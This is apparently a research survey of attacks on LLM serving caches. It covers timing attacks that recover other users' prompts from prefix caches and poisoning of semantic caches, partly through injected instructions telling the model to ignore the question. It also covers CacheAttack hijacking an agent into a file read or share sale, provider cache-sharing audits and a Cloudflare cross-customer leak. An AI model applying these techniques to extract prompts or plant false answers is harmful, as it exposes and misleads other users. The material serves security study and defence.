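Training the guesser on the wrong subject made the attack less efficient. A guesser trained on finance needed 54% more requests on PubMedQA than an untrained one. Larger models didn't help much, and after training, the 3-billion-parameter guesser beat the 14-billion-parameter one on all three datasets. Suitable training data therefore helps an attacker more than the expensive hardware needed to run a larger model.

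These counts appear to cover only the guesses. Each batch of 20 guesses also included 40 filler requests, so a server would receive three times as many requests.

A trained LLM was much less useful in InputSnatch, where it recovered no fields within the limits. The size of each guess probably explains the difference. In SGLang, a guess can be corrected after every token, while InputSnatch could test a guess only after the model had generated an entire field.

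Some personal details are easier to guess than others. Pennas and colleagues ran an automated detector on three collections of chats and found personal information in 19% to 27% of the prompts. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, could fill in the hidden details in 23% to 53% of those prompts. This measured only how predictable the details were, but it suggests that an attacker could guess many of them without a specially trained model.

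### Why the success rates are not comparable

Besides giving their attackers different goals and prior knowledge, the studies count success differently:

| Reported rate | What it measures | Main limit on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, Song and colleagues | Hits detected in tests of a single token | Ten comparisons per token |
| 89%, Song and colleagues | Tokens recovered | 80 guesses per token |
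| 95%, Wu, Zhang and colleagues | Prompts recovered at least in part | GPU memory |
| 12.5%, Zheng and colleagues | Forms with every field correct | Five minutes |
| 90%, Wang, Zheng and colleagues | Finance prompts recovered | 1,000 requests per prompt |

InputSnatch had to recover entire fields from a cache with 16-token blocks in a few minutes, while PromptPeek could work token by token and counted an incomplete prompt as a success, so InputSnatch's 12.5% doesn't make it a weaker attack. The request counts aren't comparable either, because Song and colleagues count every repeated measurement, while Wu, Zhang and colleagues count each guess once and omit the fillers.

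Addagada's 100% success rates for all three attacks on an unprotected cache come from a simulation in which the attacker's probe always finds the victim's entry. Addagada describes these rates as controls that follow from how the simulation works, so they are not further experimental evidence. Only the timing measurements used real servers.

### What survives in current engines

vLLM 0.26.0 refuses to start with one-token blocks, as Addagada found, so token-by-token attacks no longer work on it. A simulation by Song and colleagues shows how quickly larger units reduce success. When the attacker had to guess four tokens at once instead of one, the recovery rate fell from 91.5% to 49.0%.

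Attacks on known templates remain possible, since InputSnatch worked with 16-token blocks, the same size current vLLM uses. However, InputSnatch was tested on a vLLM version from 2024. Addagada measured a timing gap in the newer version but didn't try to recover a prompt from it.

SGLang remains more exposed because it still matches prompts token by token, as *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving Engines* (2026) confirms. SGLang now handles requests in order of arrival by default, so PromptPeek and OptiLeak would need an operator to turn longest-prefix-match scheduling back on, but the difference in TTFT remains. In November 2026, Yan and Zhang tested a defence against three published timing attacks on SGLang, using models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

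The risk also depends on what users' prompts have in common. Free-text chats rarely begin with the same words, so an attacker has little shared text to work from. Addagada considers coding assistants and agents more worrying, because they put long and often confidential material, such as a company's source code, at the start of each request. Long shared prefixes also produce the clearest timing signal.

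New hybrid models such as Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3 may unintentionally make token-by-token attacks harder. Their servers resume from saved checkpoints, so one more correct token would usually fall short of the next checkpoint and save no work. A long matching document could still make a noticeable difference in response time. No one has published a test of these attacks on such a model, and all the attacks on prefix caches described here ran on the researchers' own servers. On a public service, the attacker's request would also have to reach the machine that holds the victim's data, a problem that Wu, Zhang and colleagues left for future work.

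## Experiments on poisoning semantic caches

A hit in a semantic cache reveals that somebody asked something similar and returns the answer to that earlier request. An attacker can therefore store a false answer under a request similar to a common question and have the cache serve it to other people.

Wu, Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about which cafes to visit in San Francisco. An attacker who wants the answer to name a particular cafe sends a request containing the whole question plus text that promotes that cafe. The added text determines the LLM's answer but has little effect on the embedding, which summarises the entire request and still mostly reflects the question. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of attack with the same structure, in which one part of the request keeps it close to the target question and the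 rest controls the answer.

### Four conditions for a successful attack

Wu, Wang and colleagues list four conditions an attack must meet: the LLM gives the chosen answer, the request is similar enough to the target question, no competing entry interferes, and the poisoned entry persists.

The attacker writes the whole request, so they can fairly easily get the model to give the answer they want. The researchers tested three kinds of wording: a direct request for the desired text, false background information that supports it, and an injected instruction to ignore the question.

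An attacker who doesn't know the embedding model can achieve similarity to the target question by repeating it word for word. An attacker who knows the model can use a program to adjust the wording and increase the similarity. In the tests, the average similarity was 0.87 without knowledge of the model and 0.94 with it.

A competing entry can interfere with a poisoning attack at two points. If the attacker's request matches something already in the cache, the cache returns that entry and stores nothing new. In one failed attempt, the attacker wanted people who asked about the Earth's inner core to receive the answer "molten rock". The cache already held a question about the name for molten rock beneath the surface, so the attacker's request matched it and never reached the LLM. Even after the attacker has planted an entry, another entry may be closer to the target question, and the cache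 then returns that one instead.

GPTCache lets a request skip the lookup and still store its answer. If an application exposes this option to its users, an attacker can plant an entry even when the cache already contains a match. Otherwise, the attacker has to wait until that match leaves the cache or push it out with unrelated requests.

Persistence means keeping the poisoned entry in the cache until a user's query hits it. The attacker can check that the entry is still there by asking the target question. But if the entry is gone, the LLM answers correctly and the cache stores that answer, which then competes with the attacker's next attempt.

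### Success rates on GPTCache and three cloud services

Wu, Wang and colleagues ran 500 attempts per setting. For each attempt, they picked a random target from three public question-and-answer datasets and filled the cache with 1,000 other questions from the same datasets. The similarity threshold was 0.75 on AWS and 0.8 on the other systems. An attempt succeeded if the returned answer had the same meaning as the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. An LLM judged whether the meanings matched, and it agreed with a human check on 148 of 150 samples.

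| Wording | GPTCache, embedding model unknown | GPTCache, embedding model known | AWS | Azure | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 84% | 86% | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| False background | 78% | 87% | 76% | 90% | 77% |
| Injected instruction | 94% | 98% | 87% | 91% | 93% |
| Average | 85% | 90% | 81% | 89% | 87% |

The paper's headline figure of 88% for GPTCache combines the results from the two GPTCache columns. The paper reports 82% for AWS, slightly more than the average of its own AWS results.

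Knowing the embedding model raised the average success rate on GPTCache by only five percentage points. Keeping the model secret therefore gives operators little protection, because an attacker can usually succeed by repeating the question. Injected instructions worked best on every system, though they are the easiest for filters to recognise.

GPTCache can store generated images as well as text. In a test of this feature, the attacker tried to put a Nike logo into pictures that other people requested. This worked in 78% of attempts when the attacker didn't know the embedding model and 84% when they did.

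Users can also receive the false answer when they paraphrase the target question. The researchers chose 20 target questions and had an LLM write 20 paraphrases of each. On GPTCache, an average of 95.7% of the paraphrases returned the false answer when the attacker didn't know the embedding model, and 70.0% when the attacker did. The rate was lower when the attacker knew the model because the program had fitted the attacker's request closely to one exact wording.

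The 95.7% rate is higher than the 85% success rate for exact questions, so the researchers presumably measured it only on entries they had planted successfully. Twenty targets is a small sample, and people may rephrase questions more freely than an LLM does.

### Competition from genuine questions

The 1,000 cached questions were a random sample, so few would have been close to the target. In a separate experiment, Wu, Wang and colleagues varied how similar the cached questions were to the target. The attack succeeded less often as similarity rose, with a marked decline above an average of about 0.8. Increasing the number of cached questions from zero to 5,000 had little effect.

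Poisoning may therefore succeed less often in real traffic than in the headline results, because a busy service has probably already cached correct answers to many popular questions. New questions are more vulnerable. When news breaks, many people ask about it at once, and an attacker who asks early may plant an answer before a correct one is cached.

### Steering customers to a competitor

Wu, Ying and colleagues tested poisoning in a simulated customer-service system. The attacker wanted customers who asked to cancel a subscription to see a recommendation for a fictional competitor, "Fantastic Music". The attacker planted hundreds of differently worded cancellation requests, each with the promotional text added, rather than aiming one entry at one question.

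The researchers took 999 real examples of such requests from a public customer-service dataset and kept 100 as the victims' questions. An LLM wrote the attacker's versions. With GPTCache at its default threshold of 0.8, the victims' questions hit poisoned entries 66% of the time on average. The rate peaked at 72% when the cache held more than 500 poisoned entries. The paper's introduction gives 75%, which matches neither result. Poisoning the cache with 500 requests would cost about $0.75.

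For comparison, the researchers filled the cache with the remaining 899 genuine requests, which generally produced more hits than the poisoned ones. They didn't put both kinds in the cache together, so the test doesn't show how often a poisoned entry would be returned instead of a correct one.

### Adding retrieved documents

RAG can make poisoning easier if the application adds the retrieved documents to the prompt before it checks the cache, because the cache then computes its key from the documents and the question together. Two questions on the same subject tend to retrieve the same documents, so their prompts share much of their text and the difference between the questions has less effect on the key.

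Wu, Ying and colleagues tested this by adding the three most relevant of 799 customer-service dialogues to each question. The average similarity between poisoned and genuine requests rose from about 0.77 to 0.83. With the dialogues added, 100 poisoned requests worked about as well as 500 had without them, which cut the cost of the attack to $0.15.

The researchers lowered the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 for the test, which may explain part of this improvement. The rise in similarity doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is better evidence that documents help the attacker.

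Only 92% of the hits on poisoned entries returned a poisoned answer. Wu, Ying and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the genuine documents, which the LLM received along with the attacker's text when it generated the stored answer. An application can avoid the rise in similarity by checking the cache with the question alone, before it retrieves any documents.

### CacheAttack and unrelated requests

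An attacker's request doesn't have to contain the target question. CacheAttack, a method by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, starts with a malicious instruction on another subject. A program then uses a public embedding model, in place of the service's own, to search for a suffix that moves the request's embedding close to that of the victim's question.

The method has two versions. The first tests every candidate suffix on the target service and uses response times to detect cache hits. It has to wait for each failed attempt to expire before trying again, which makes it slower and easier to notice. The second version screens candidates on the attacker's own copy of a cache and sends only the promising ones to the target.

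The main test used 50 benign questions and 4,185 malicious instructions, with GPTCache's threshold at 0.8. The table shows how often the benign questions hit the attacker's entries. It includes results for a semantic KV cache, which reuses KV data instead of finished answers.

| Cache | Every candidate tested on the target | Candidates screened first |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| Semantic KV cache | 85.8% | 80.4% |
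| AWS Bedrock | 80.6% | 78.2% |
| Azure | 88.3% | 86.7% |

A hit did not always deliver the malicious content, because the LLM sometimes refused the attacker's instruction. On GPTCache, 81.1% of the benign questions received a hijacked answer when the attacker tested every candidate on the target, and 77.1% when the attacker screened candidates first. With only 50 questions, these rates could easily be off by nine or ten percentage points.

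The choice of LLM made little difference. Across five LLMs, the hit rate with screened candidates ranged from 81.0% to 84.6%. The choice of embedding model mattered much more:

| Model the cache uses | Attacker practised on MiniLM | Attacker practised on GTE | Attacker practised on E5 | Attacker practised on BGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 93.4% | 80.1% | 55.9% | 50.7% |
| GTE | 78.6% | 92.1% | 60.4% | 56.1% |
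| E5 | 54.2% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 86.9% |
| BGE | 49.8% | 52.6% | 81.7% | 93.1% |

In the main test on GPTCache, the attacker prepared the attack using the embedding model BGE, while the cache used E5. This pairing favours the attacker most among the 12 pairings of different models, which average 64%. An attacker who picks a public model without knowing which one the service uses should therefore expect a lower rate than in the main test, although the rates on AWS and Azure were higher than for most of these pairings.

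### Hijacking an agent's actions

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also adapted a public tool-use benchmark to test whether an attacker could make an agent reuse the wrong cached tool call. The attack's hit rate was 90.6% with a semantic cache and 87.1% with a semantic KV cache.

With the semantic cache, the agent's rate of correct tool choices fell from 93.2% to 8.7%, and its rate of correct final answers from 87.0% to 3.2%. The paper defines the 8.7% as the share of cases in which the agent chose the attacker's tool, but this can't be right if the attack hit more than 90% of the time. The number makes sense as the share of correct choices, because if the 9.4% of requests that missed the cache had the usual accuracy of 93.2%, 8.8% of all choices would be correct.

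All these attacks used the same harmful action, a command that reads a file of account information. The test therefore shows that an attacker can divert many different tasks to one action, but it does not show whether other harmful actions would work as well.

The case study of a financial agent shows how a false hit could cost a user money. The attacker got the agent to produce a response containing an order to sell 5,000 shares, and GPTCache stored the response. When the victim asked about market news, the question hit that entry and the agent placed the order from the victim's account. Without the attack, the agent gave cautious advice and made no trade.

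This was a single demonstration, and the harm depended on two design choices. The cache stored actions along with text, and the agent carried out a cached trade without asking the user to confirm it.

### Later tests of the same attacks

Two groups have since repeated these attacks to test defences, and their results without any defence can be used to check the original figures. Liang and colleagues used 500 samples per attack, with two LLMs and two embedding models. For CacheAttack, the LLM gave the attacker's chosen answer in 95% of attempts, and 79% to 80% of the resulting cache entries matched the target question. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 75%.

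They also tested an optimised version of Wu, Wang and colleagues' injected instruction. The LLM complied in 73% to 74% of attempts, and 82% to 95% of the resulting cache entries matched, for an overall success rate of 61% to 69%. This is well below the 94% and 98% that Wu, Wang and colleagues reported on GPTCache.

The length of the false answers may explain some of the difference. Wu, Wang and colleagues mostly asked for wrong answers of one to three words, such as a false name or date. Liang and colleagues used malicious responses in categories such as advertising and brand damage, which an LLM may be less likely to repeat.

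Zhang, Yao and colleagues, some of whom also developed CacheAttack, tested about 800 poisoned entries for each attack. Without a defence, CacheAttack succeeded 91.6% of the time, and the attack by Wu, Wang and colleagues succeeded 80.2% of the time. Zhang, Yao and colleagues also designed an attack that puts the false claim in a natural-looking question of ordinary length. It succeeded only 30.0% of the time, which suggests that attackers lose some control over the answer when they make their requests less noticeable.

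### Why raising the threshold costs hits

Raising the similarity threshold can reject legitimate paraphrases before it blocks poisoned entries, because an attacker who copies the target question can score higher than a person who rephrases it. For example, if a legitimate paraphrase scores 0.84 and the attacker's request scores 0.87, any threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts the attack. A threshold of 0.80 accepts both, 0.86 rejects only the paraphrase, and 0.90 rejects both.

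Zhang, Yao and colleagues raised the threshold until the cache rejected 5% of valid hits. This blocked 95.5% of CacheAttack's entries, but only 37.2% of those from Wu, Wang and colleagues' attack and 24.0% of those from the new, natural-looking attack. A stricter threshold therefore works much better against computer-generated suffixes than against fluent text.

The three original studies found different effects:

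- Wu, Wang and colleagues report that success stayed stable until the threshold exceeded 0.95, then dropped sharply.
- Wu, Ying and colleagues saw hits on poisoned entries fall sharply above 0.75, while hits on genuine entries also declined.
- Zhang, Liu and colleagues found a gradual decline between 0.75 and 0.90.

Wu, Wang and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with their own similarity scores. When attackers didn't know the embedding model, scores on the dataset averaged between 0.82 and 0.93, depending on the wording. Many of those attempts should have failed well before the threshold reached 0.95.

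A similarity threshold that works for one embedding model may not work for another. In the same study, the average similarity for each wording and dataset ranged from 0.78 to 0.90 on AWS and from 0.89 to 0.94 on Azure. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore have excluded many attempts on AWS but fewer on Azure.

Even with a high similarity threshold, a semantic cache can return many wrong answers without being poisoned. Zhang, Yao and colleagues replayed 63,796 real chat prompts with a threshold of 0.90. In 84.2% of the cache hits, the benchmark classed the new prompt and the cached prompt as needing different answers. The figure in *InstCache* was about 30% at the same threshold, but with different prompts and a different embedding model.

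### How long a poisoned entry lasts

To estimate how often an attacker would have to plant an entry to keep it in GPTCache, Wu, Wang and colleagues simulated users who each sent 40 requests every three hours. Five hundred such users send about two requests a second. If every request added an entry, a cache of 1,000 entries that removes the oldest first would replace all its contents in about nine minutes, and the attacker would then have to plant the entry again. The attacker has to send requests more often when the service is busier and less often when the cache is larger, but needed less than one request a minute in all the simulations.

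Wu, Wang and colleagues assumed that entries in the cloud services' caches expire after ten seconds. They took this figure from Alibaba and applied it to AWS and Azure, which had no default. In Higress's documentation for Alibaba's gateway, ten seconds is the time limit for a response from the cache service, while the default lifetime of an entry is zero, meaning that it never expires. Alibaba Cloud's documentation also says that the default setup keeps entries indefinitely. Unless the default has changed since the tests, the researchers appear to have mistaken the response time limit for the lifetime of an entry.

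If so, their estimate of 8,600 requests and $0.90 a day is far too high for Alibaba's cache, where a single request might be enough to keep an entry. Other systems fall between these extremes. Microsoft's sample configuration for Azure's API gateway keeps entries for 60 seconds. *内存语义缓存 (In-Memory Semantic Cache)*, a documentation page for vLLM Semantic Router, which routes requests between models, gives a sample configuration that keeps entries for one hour, with a threshold of 0.8 and a limit of 1,000 entries.

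| Lifetime of an entry | Where it applies | Times a day the attacker must plant it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Wu, Wang and colleagues' cloud tests | 8,640 |
| 60 seconds | Microsoft's sample | 1,440 |
| 1 hour | vLLM Semantic Router's sample | 24 |
| No time limit | Higress's default | Once, unless something else removes the entry |

These counts assume that the attacker always sends the first request after an entry expires. In a cache that doesn't extend an entry's lifetime on a hit, a poisoned request sent before expiry only returns the existing answer, so the attacker has to send it just after expiry, before anyone else asks the question. If the attacker sends one request a second at random times, and genuine users together do the same, the attacker would be first only about half the time. Each time a genuine user is first, the correct answer stays in the cache for a full lifetime.

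When cache entries have a long lifetime, a correct answer already in the cache can block poisoning for as long as it remains there. But if the attacker caches a false answer first, it can last just as long, and an operator may have to delete it by hand.

### Who would receive the false answer

Wu, Wang and colleagues tested caching tools from AWS, Azure and Alibaba on their own deployments, with only simulated users. The results show that the tools can return poisoned answers under the tested settings, but not whether any company's live service does so or how many real users would see such an answer.

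All the attacks also assume that the attacker and the victim share a cache. Whether they do depends on the product and its settings. GPTCache shares one cache by default. Traefik's gateway keeps each caller's cache private unless the operator chooses to share it, according to its documentation, *Semantic Cache*. Alibaba Cloud lets operators separate tenants by giving their keys different prefixes.

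Microsoft's sample configuration separates cache entries by subscription, but Microsoft's *Get cached responses of Azure OpenAI API requests* lists that setting as optional. Even with the setting on, an application's users can poison each other's answers if the application sends all their requests under one subscription.

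## Measurements of commercial services

Only the provider of a commercial service knows for certain whether its customers share a cache, and some providers don't disclose this. Researchers have therefore tested services by sending prompts from their own accounts and looking for signs of a cache hit.

### Comparing hits with misses

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such test, which covered 17 providers in September and early October 2024. The prompts were 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, which tokenizers turn into 5,000 tokens. Two such prompts have less than a 10^-25 chance of starting with the same 15 letters, so another user's prompt almost certainly would not cause an accidental cache hit.

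The researchers timed misses by sending new prompts. To time likely hits, they sent a prompt from a "victim" account, then timed an "attacker" account's prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens and a different ending. They collected 250 timings of each kind in random order so that changes in server load would affect both sets alike.

They compared the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any time t, let F_hit(t) be the share of likely hits that arrived within t, and F_miss(t) the share of misses. The test uses the largest gap between them:

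D = max_t [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

Without caching, both sets come from the same distribution and D should be small. With n samples of each kind, the probability that chance alone produces a gap of at least D is approximately

p ≈ exp(−n D²)

Suppose 80% of the likely hits arrive within 0.4 seconds but only 30% of the misses do. Then D is at least 0.5, and with 250 samples of each kind, p is at most about 10^-27. Gu and colleagues required p to be below 10^-8, and lower still when they ran several tests on one service. With the same number of samples, a gap of about 28 percentage points is enough to bring p below 10^-8.

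The tests began with identical prompts from a single account and continued only on services where this detected caching. The next tests used prompts that began the same way but ended differently, sent first from one account, then from two accounts in the same organisation, then from accounts in different organisations. A large service may have many servers with separate caches, so the account acting as the victim sent each prompt once, then five times, then 25 times, until the test detected a difference. A test with 25 repeats used about 34 million tokens, which cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models.

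### Seven providers that shared caches between customers

Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. At seven of them, customers in different organisations shared a cache.

| Provider | Model | Widest sharing detected | Victim requests needed | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate | Llama 3 8B | All customers | 1 | 1.00 |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 1 | 0.90 |
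| Fireworks | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 1 | 0.79 |
| DeepInfra | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 5 | 0.84 |
| Lepton | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 5 | 0.71 |
| Azure | text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 25 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 25 | 0.79 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | One organisation | 1 | 0.86 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | One organisation | 1 | 0.84 |

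Average precision measures how well a single response time separates hits from misses. Random guessing would score 0.5 here, and perfect separation would score 1. On Replicate, every likely hit was faster than every miss, which gave the smallest p-value that 250 samples of each kind can produce.

OpenAI is among the seven because of its embedding model. For its chat model, GPT-4o mini, the researchers found cache sharing only within an organisation, as OpenAI's documentation stated. The result for Anthropic also matched its documentation.

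On the three services where one victim request was enough to detect cache sharing between organisations, the timing test's average precision was fairly stable for prompts above about 1,000 tokens but fell towards chance as prompts became very short. The researchers also tried to recover unknown prompts rather than just confirm known ones, as others had done in the laboratory, but they couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token.

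The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI had stopped this sharing on its embedding model by the time the paper came out. The table therefore describes the services as of autumn 2024.

### What timing revealed about an embedding model

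OpenAI had not published the architecture of text-embedding-3-small, but Gu and colleagues conclude from their audit that it is a decoder-only transformer, assuming it is a transformer at all. Some embedding models are encoders, in which each token attends to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Changing the end of a prompt then changes the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, so the server can't reuse them. The audit found cache hits between prompts with different endings, so the model must use a causal mask, as chat models do. A different ending also produced a different embedding, which rules out a cache that returned a stored result for a similar prompt.

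The embeddings also showed traces of the cache. When the researchers sent the same prompt repeatedly, the embeddings in the fast responses differed from most of the slow ones by roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001 per coordinate. The researchers suggest that the server stored the cached keys and values at lower numerical precision. A prefix cache that rounds its data this way can slightly change the output even when the match is correct.

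### Repeated requests to eleven services

Song and colleagues had made a simpler check of 11 services on 29 August 2024. They sent a new request, repeated it several times, and compared the delays. They used a high temperature setting, which makes the model's wording vary more. If the wording changed but the first token came sooner on the repeats, the service was reusing KV data rather than returning a stored answer.

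Seven services showed signs of caching: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, DeepSeek, Moonshot, DeepInfra, Fireworks and SiliconFlow. The time saved was typically several hundred milliseconds on requests of 200 to 2,000 tokens. Google Gemini, Groq, Alibaba's Qwen-max and Baidu's Ernie showed no sign of caching.

The paper labels these results "KV cache sharing", but it doesn't mention using separate accounts for this check. The results show that the services reused work between requests, but don't establish that they did so between customers. By late December 2024, the timing difference at OpenAI was no longer stable, although the API still reported cache hits.

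### What an outside audit can establish

A positive result in Gu and colleagues' final test shows that two unrelated customers could share a cache on that service, with that model, at that time. It doesn't show that anyone exploited this, because the researchers controlled both accounts, sent prompts of random letters, and could not see other customers' activity.

A negative timing result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Gu and colleagues' timing test detected no caching at nine providers, including DeepSeek, which was in fact caching. DeepSeek's API reports how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache, and these counts confirmed that the researchers had produced cache hits, but the hits weren't measurably faster than misses. Song and colleagues had seen a timing difference at DeepSeek a few weeks earlier, but they compared average delays on different prompts, and it isn't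 clear why the two studies disagree. Gu and colleagues also used the token counts to verify DeepSeek's statement that it kept each user's cache separate, which they could not have done by timing.

The test can also fail to detect occasional sharing. If one probe in ten hits the cache, the two curves will differ by at most about ten percentage points, far less than the 28 needed. A probe may miss the cache because it reached a different server or because the entry had expired, and a provider could hide hits by delaying the responses.

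### Gateways that pool their customers

Song and colleagues tested DeepSeek's live service with a document-summarising application that sent all its users' requests through one DeepSeek account, so DeepSeek couldn't tell the users apart. One user uploaded documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens. Another submitted candidate documents and timed the answers to find out which ones the first user had uploaded. With a cut-off of 2.0 seconds, the second user detected 89% of the uploaded documents and wrongly identified 5% of the others as uploaded.

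Gateways create the same situation on a larger scale. A gateway such as OpenRouter gives customers a single interface to many providers and usually forwards their requests under its own credentials. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested the effect in November and December 2025, using a method based on Gu and colleagues' audit. For each provider and route, the test collected 250 pairs of hits and misses with prompts of 4,096 tokens. It also used the providers' own counts of cached tokens. The table shows whether one account could hit prompts that another had sent:

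| Route | Groq | Fireworks | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly to the provider | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| OpenRouter, using its own credentials | Yes, in 100% of probes | Yes, from timing | Yes, in 4.8% of probes |
| OpenRouter, using each customer's own key | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

Fireworks shared its cache between customers in 2024, but no longer appeared to do so when Fahey contacted it directly. Token counts revealed the sharing at OpenAI. The timing test would have missed it because only 4.8% of probes hit the cache, and that test didn't even detect OpenAI's caching within a single account.

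Fahey also writes that Gu and colleagues demonstrated the token-by-token recovery of prompts across major providers. They reported the opposite.

Fahey's comparison leaves the exact cause open, because a request sent with a customer's own key may also take a different route and use different capacity. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, changed one thing at a time. They set up five open-source gateways (NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API) and deliberately gave two customers of each gateway the same upstream credential. They then sent four requests and read the cached-token count in each response. These are the counts for OpenAI:

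| Request | Cached tokens | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Customer A sends a new prompt | 0 | The prompt was not in the cache before |
| Customer B sends the same prompt | 1,408 | B can read A's cache entry |
| Customer A repeats the prompt | 1,408 | The entry is still there |
| Customer B sends an unrelated prompt | 0 | The service does not report hits for everything |

All five gateways gave this result. The same test through Anthropic's interface also showed sharing on all five, with 1,066 to 1,074 cached tokens. When the researchers gave each customer on NewAPI and LiteLLM a separately isolated credential at the provider, customer B no longer got a cache hit.

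These ten results come from configurations built to pool customers, so they don't measure how many operators pool theirs. The researchers also read the code of the five gateways and found that none gives each customer its own upstream credential by default. Buying more credentials doesn't separate customers either. Three of the gateways choose a credential for each request individually, which spreads one customer's prompts over several caches. All five can keep customers apart, but only if the operator explicitly configures them to.

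A gateway may separate customers' caches for some models but not others. In one version of Sub2API, the code for OpenAI requests let customers share a cache, while the code for Grok requests gave each customer a separate one. When one gateway forwards requests to another, the second can replace the customer's identity and undo the separation made by the first.

Providers also limit how many isolated accounts a gateway can create. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, and OpenAI creates additional organisations only on request. A large gateway with more customers than isolated accounts must make some customers share an account, however it is configured.

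Sun and colleagues found sharing on live gateways too. They listed the 28 proprietary chat models that appeared in OpenRouter's daily top 50 during the week ending 1 August 2026:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Sharing between two OpenRouter accounts on at least one route | 12 |
| No sharing on the route tested | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 11 |
| Not tested | 4 |

The 12 models accounted for 33.7% of the 28 models' tokens and 7.1% of all tokens on OpenRouter. These figures measure how popular the models were, not how much traffic was exposed, because a model can have several routes and the study used only one pair of accounts. The researchers also tested four gateways run by other operators on NewAPI or Sub2API, and found sharing on three of them. Sharing was rare on the two Sub2API services, with hits in two of nine valid tests on the first and one of eight on the second.

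On one live route to a Grok model, the researchers recovered text they had planted themselves. The text was a sequence of eight words, each chosen from the same four candidates, which gives 65,536 possible sequences. They used exact token counts to identify each word in turn, and correctly recovered all eight with 258 requests, including the controls. Two attempts with eight candidates per word failed because a probe unexpectedly missed the cache. They estimated that the same procedure would take 98,370 requests with 2,048 candidates per word. They found no stable way to recover arbitrary text from a live service.

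### Who shares a prompt cache now

Providers now document narrower sharing than Gu and colleagues found at seven of them in 2024:

| Service | Who can share a prompt cache | Date of information |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organisation, within one processing region | November 2026 |
| Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS, Microsoft Foundry | One workspace within an organisation | November 2026 |
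| Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | One organisation | November 2026 |
| Google Gemini | One project | August 2026 |
| Azure OpenAI | One subscription | April 2026 |
| DeepSeek | One user | 2024 |

The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic come from their current documentation. Anthropic announced that its cache boundary would change from organisations to workspaces on 5 February 2026, and its *Prompt caching* page now lists workspaces as the boundary for the first group of Claude services in the table. Microsoft's Azure page, *prompt caching*, gives the subscription as the boundary. The Google entry comes from Sun and colleagues' summary of Google's documentation, and the DeepSeek entry from Gu and colleagues. In Sun and colleagues' valid tests of Gemini's automatic cache, no customer got a cache hit on another customer's entries.

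None of these boundaries separates the users of an application that sends all its requests through one account. To separate them, OpenAI offers a request field, `prompt_cache_key`, and recommends a different value for each user or customer to "help prevent cache-hit probing". The application or gateway has to supply the field and pass it on. LiteLLM dropped it in both interfaces that Sun and colleagues tested.

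OpenAI's newer models also make it harder to guess a prompt word by word. From GPT-5.6 onwards, the cache stores only prefixes that have at least 1,024 tokens and end at particular points, usually the end of a message. A guess produces a hit only if it matches everything up to one of those points. Someone who already has a long document or system prompt can still check whether it is in the cache, and has at least 30 minutes to do so under the default settings. Anthropic's cache entries last five minutes by default, but each use renews them.

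The operator of each application decides who shares a cloud company's semantic cache, for example through optional settings on Azure and Alibaba Cloud. In August 2024, Song and colleagues found no built-in semantic cache in Google's Vertex AI, though operators could add a tool such as GPTCache themselves.

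## Published vulnerabilities and incidents in running systems

Customers with separate prompt caches can still receive each other's text, because a server processes their requests in the same GPU memory. This happened on Workers AI, Cloudflare's service for running open models. Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, 155 answers from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 exposed data from other customers' recent requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026), published on 26 October, attributes the exposure to a mismatch in the company's own configuration, which triggered a bug in SGLang.

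### How old memory reached Cloudflare's customers

Cloudflare ran prefill and decoding for GLM-5.3 on separate groups of GPUs. The prefill machines computed the KV data for a prompt and wrote it directly into the decode machines' memory over the network. That memory consists of pages, and when a request ends, SGLang leaves its data in them until another request overwrites it. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, notes that inference engines commonly skip erasing pages to save time. The old data is harmless as long as the engine fills every page before reading it.

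Cloudflare offered the model with a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, but the KV cache on the prefill machines had room for only 681,280, about 65% of that. A prompt between the two sizes was within the advertised limit and yet too long to process. Such a request went through these steps:

1. The decode machine reserved enough pages for the whole prompt.
2. SGLang found that the prompt was too long for the prefill machine, marked the request as rejected, and replaced the prompt with a single placeholder token.
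3. A later check tested whether the request had finished, but not whether SGLang had rejected it, so processing continued.
4. The prefill machine wrote one page.
5. The decode machine read all the reserved pages, including those that still held KV data from other customers' requests.
6. The customer received a fluent answer based on that data, with the code that normally signals success (HTTP 200).

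Cloudflare knew before the launch that the two sizes didn't match, but expected SGLang to reject long prompts with an error. Its tests covered status codes, streaming and speed, so an answer unrelated to the question would have passed. An SGLang user had reported the bug on 6 July, seven weeks before the launch, but described it as a fault that produced nonsense. On a test server with only one user, the leftover pages would contain nobody else's text, which may be why the user didn't report a leak.

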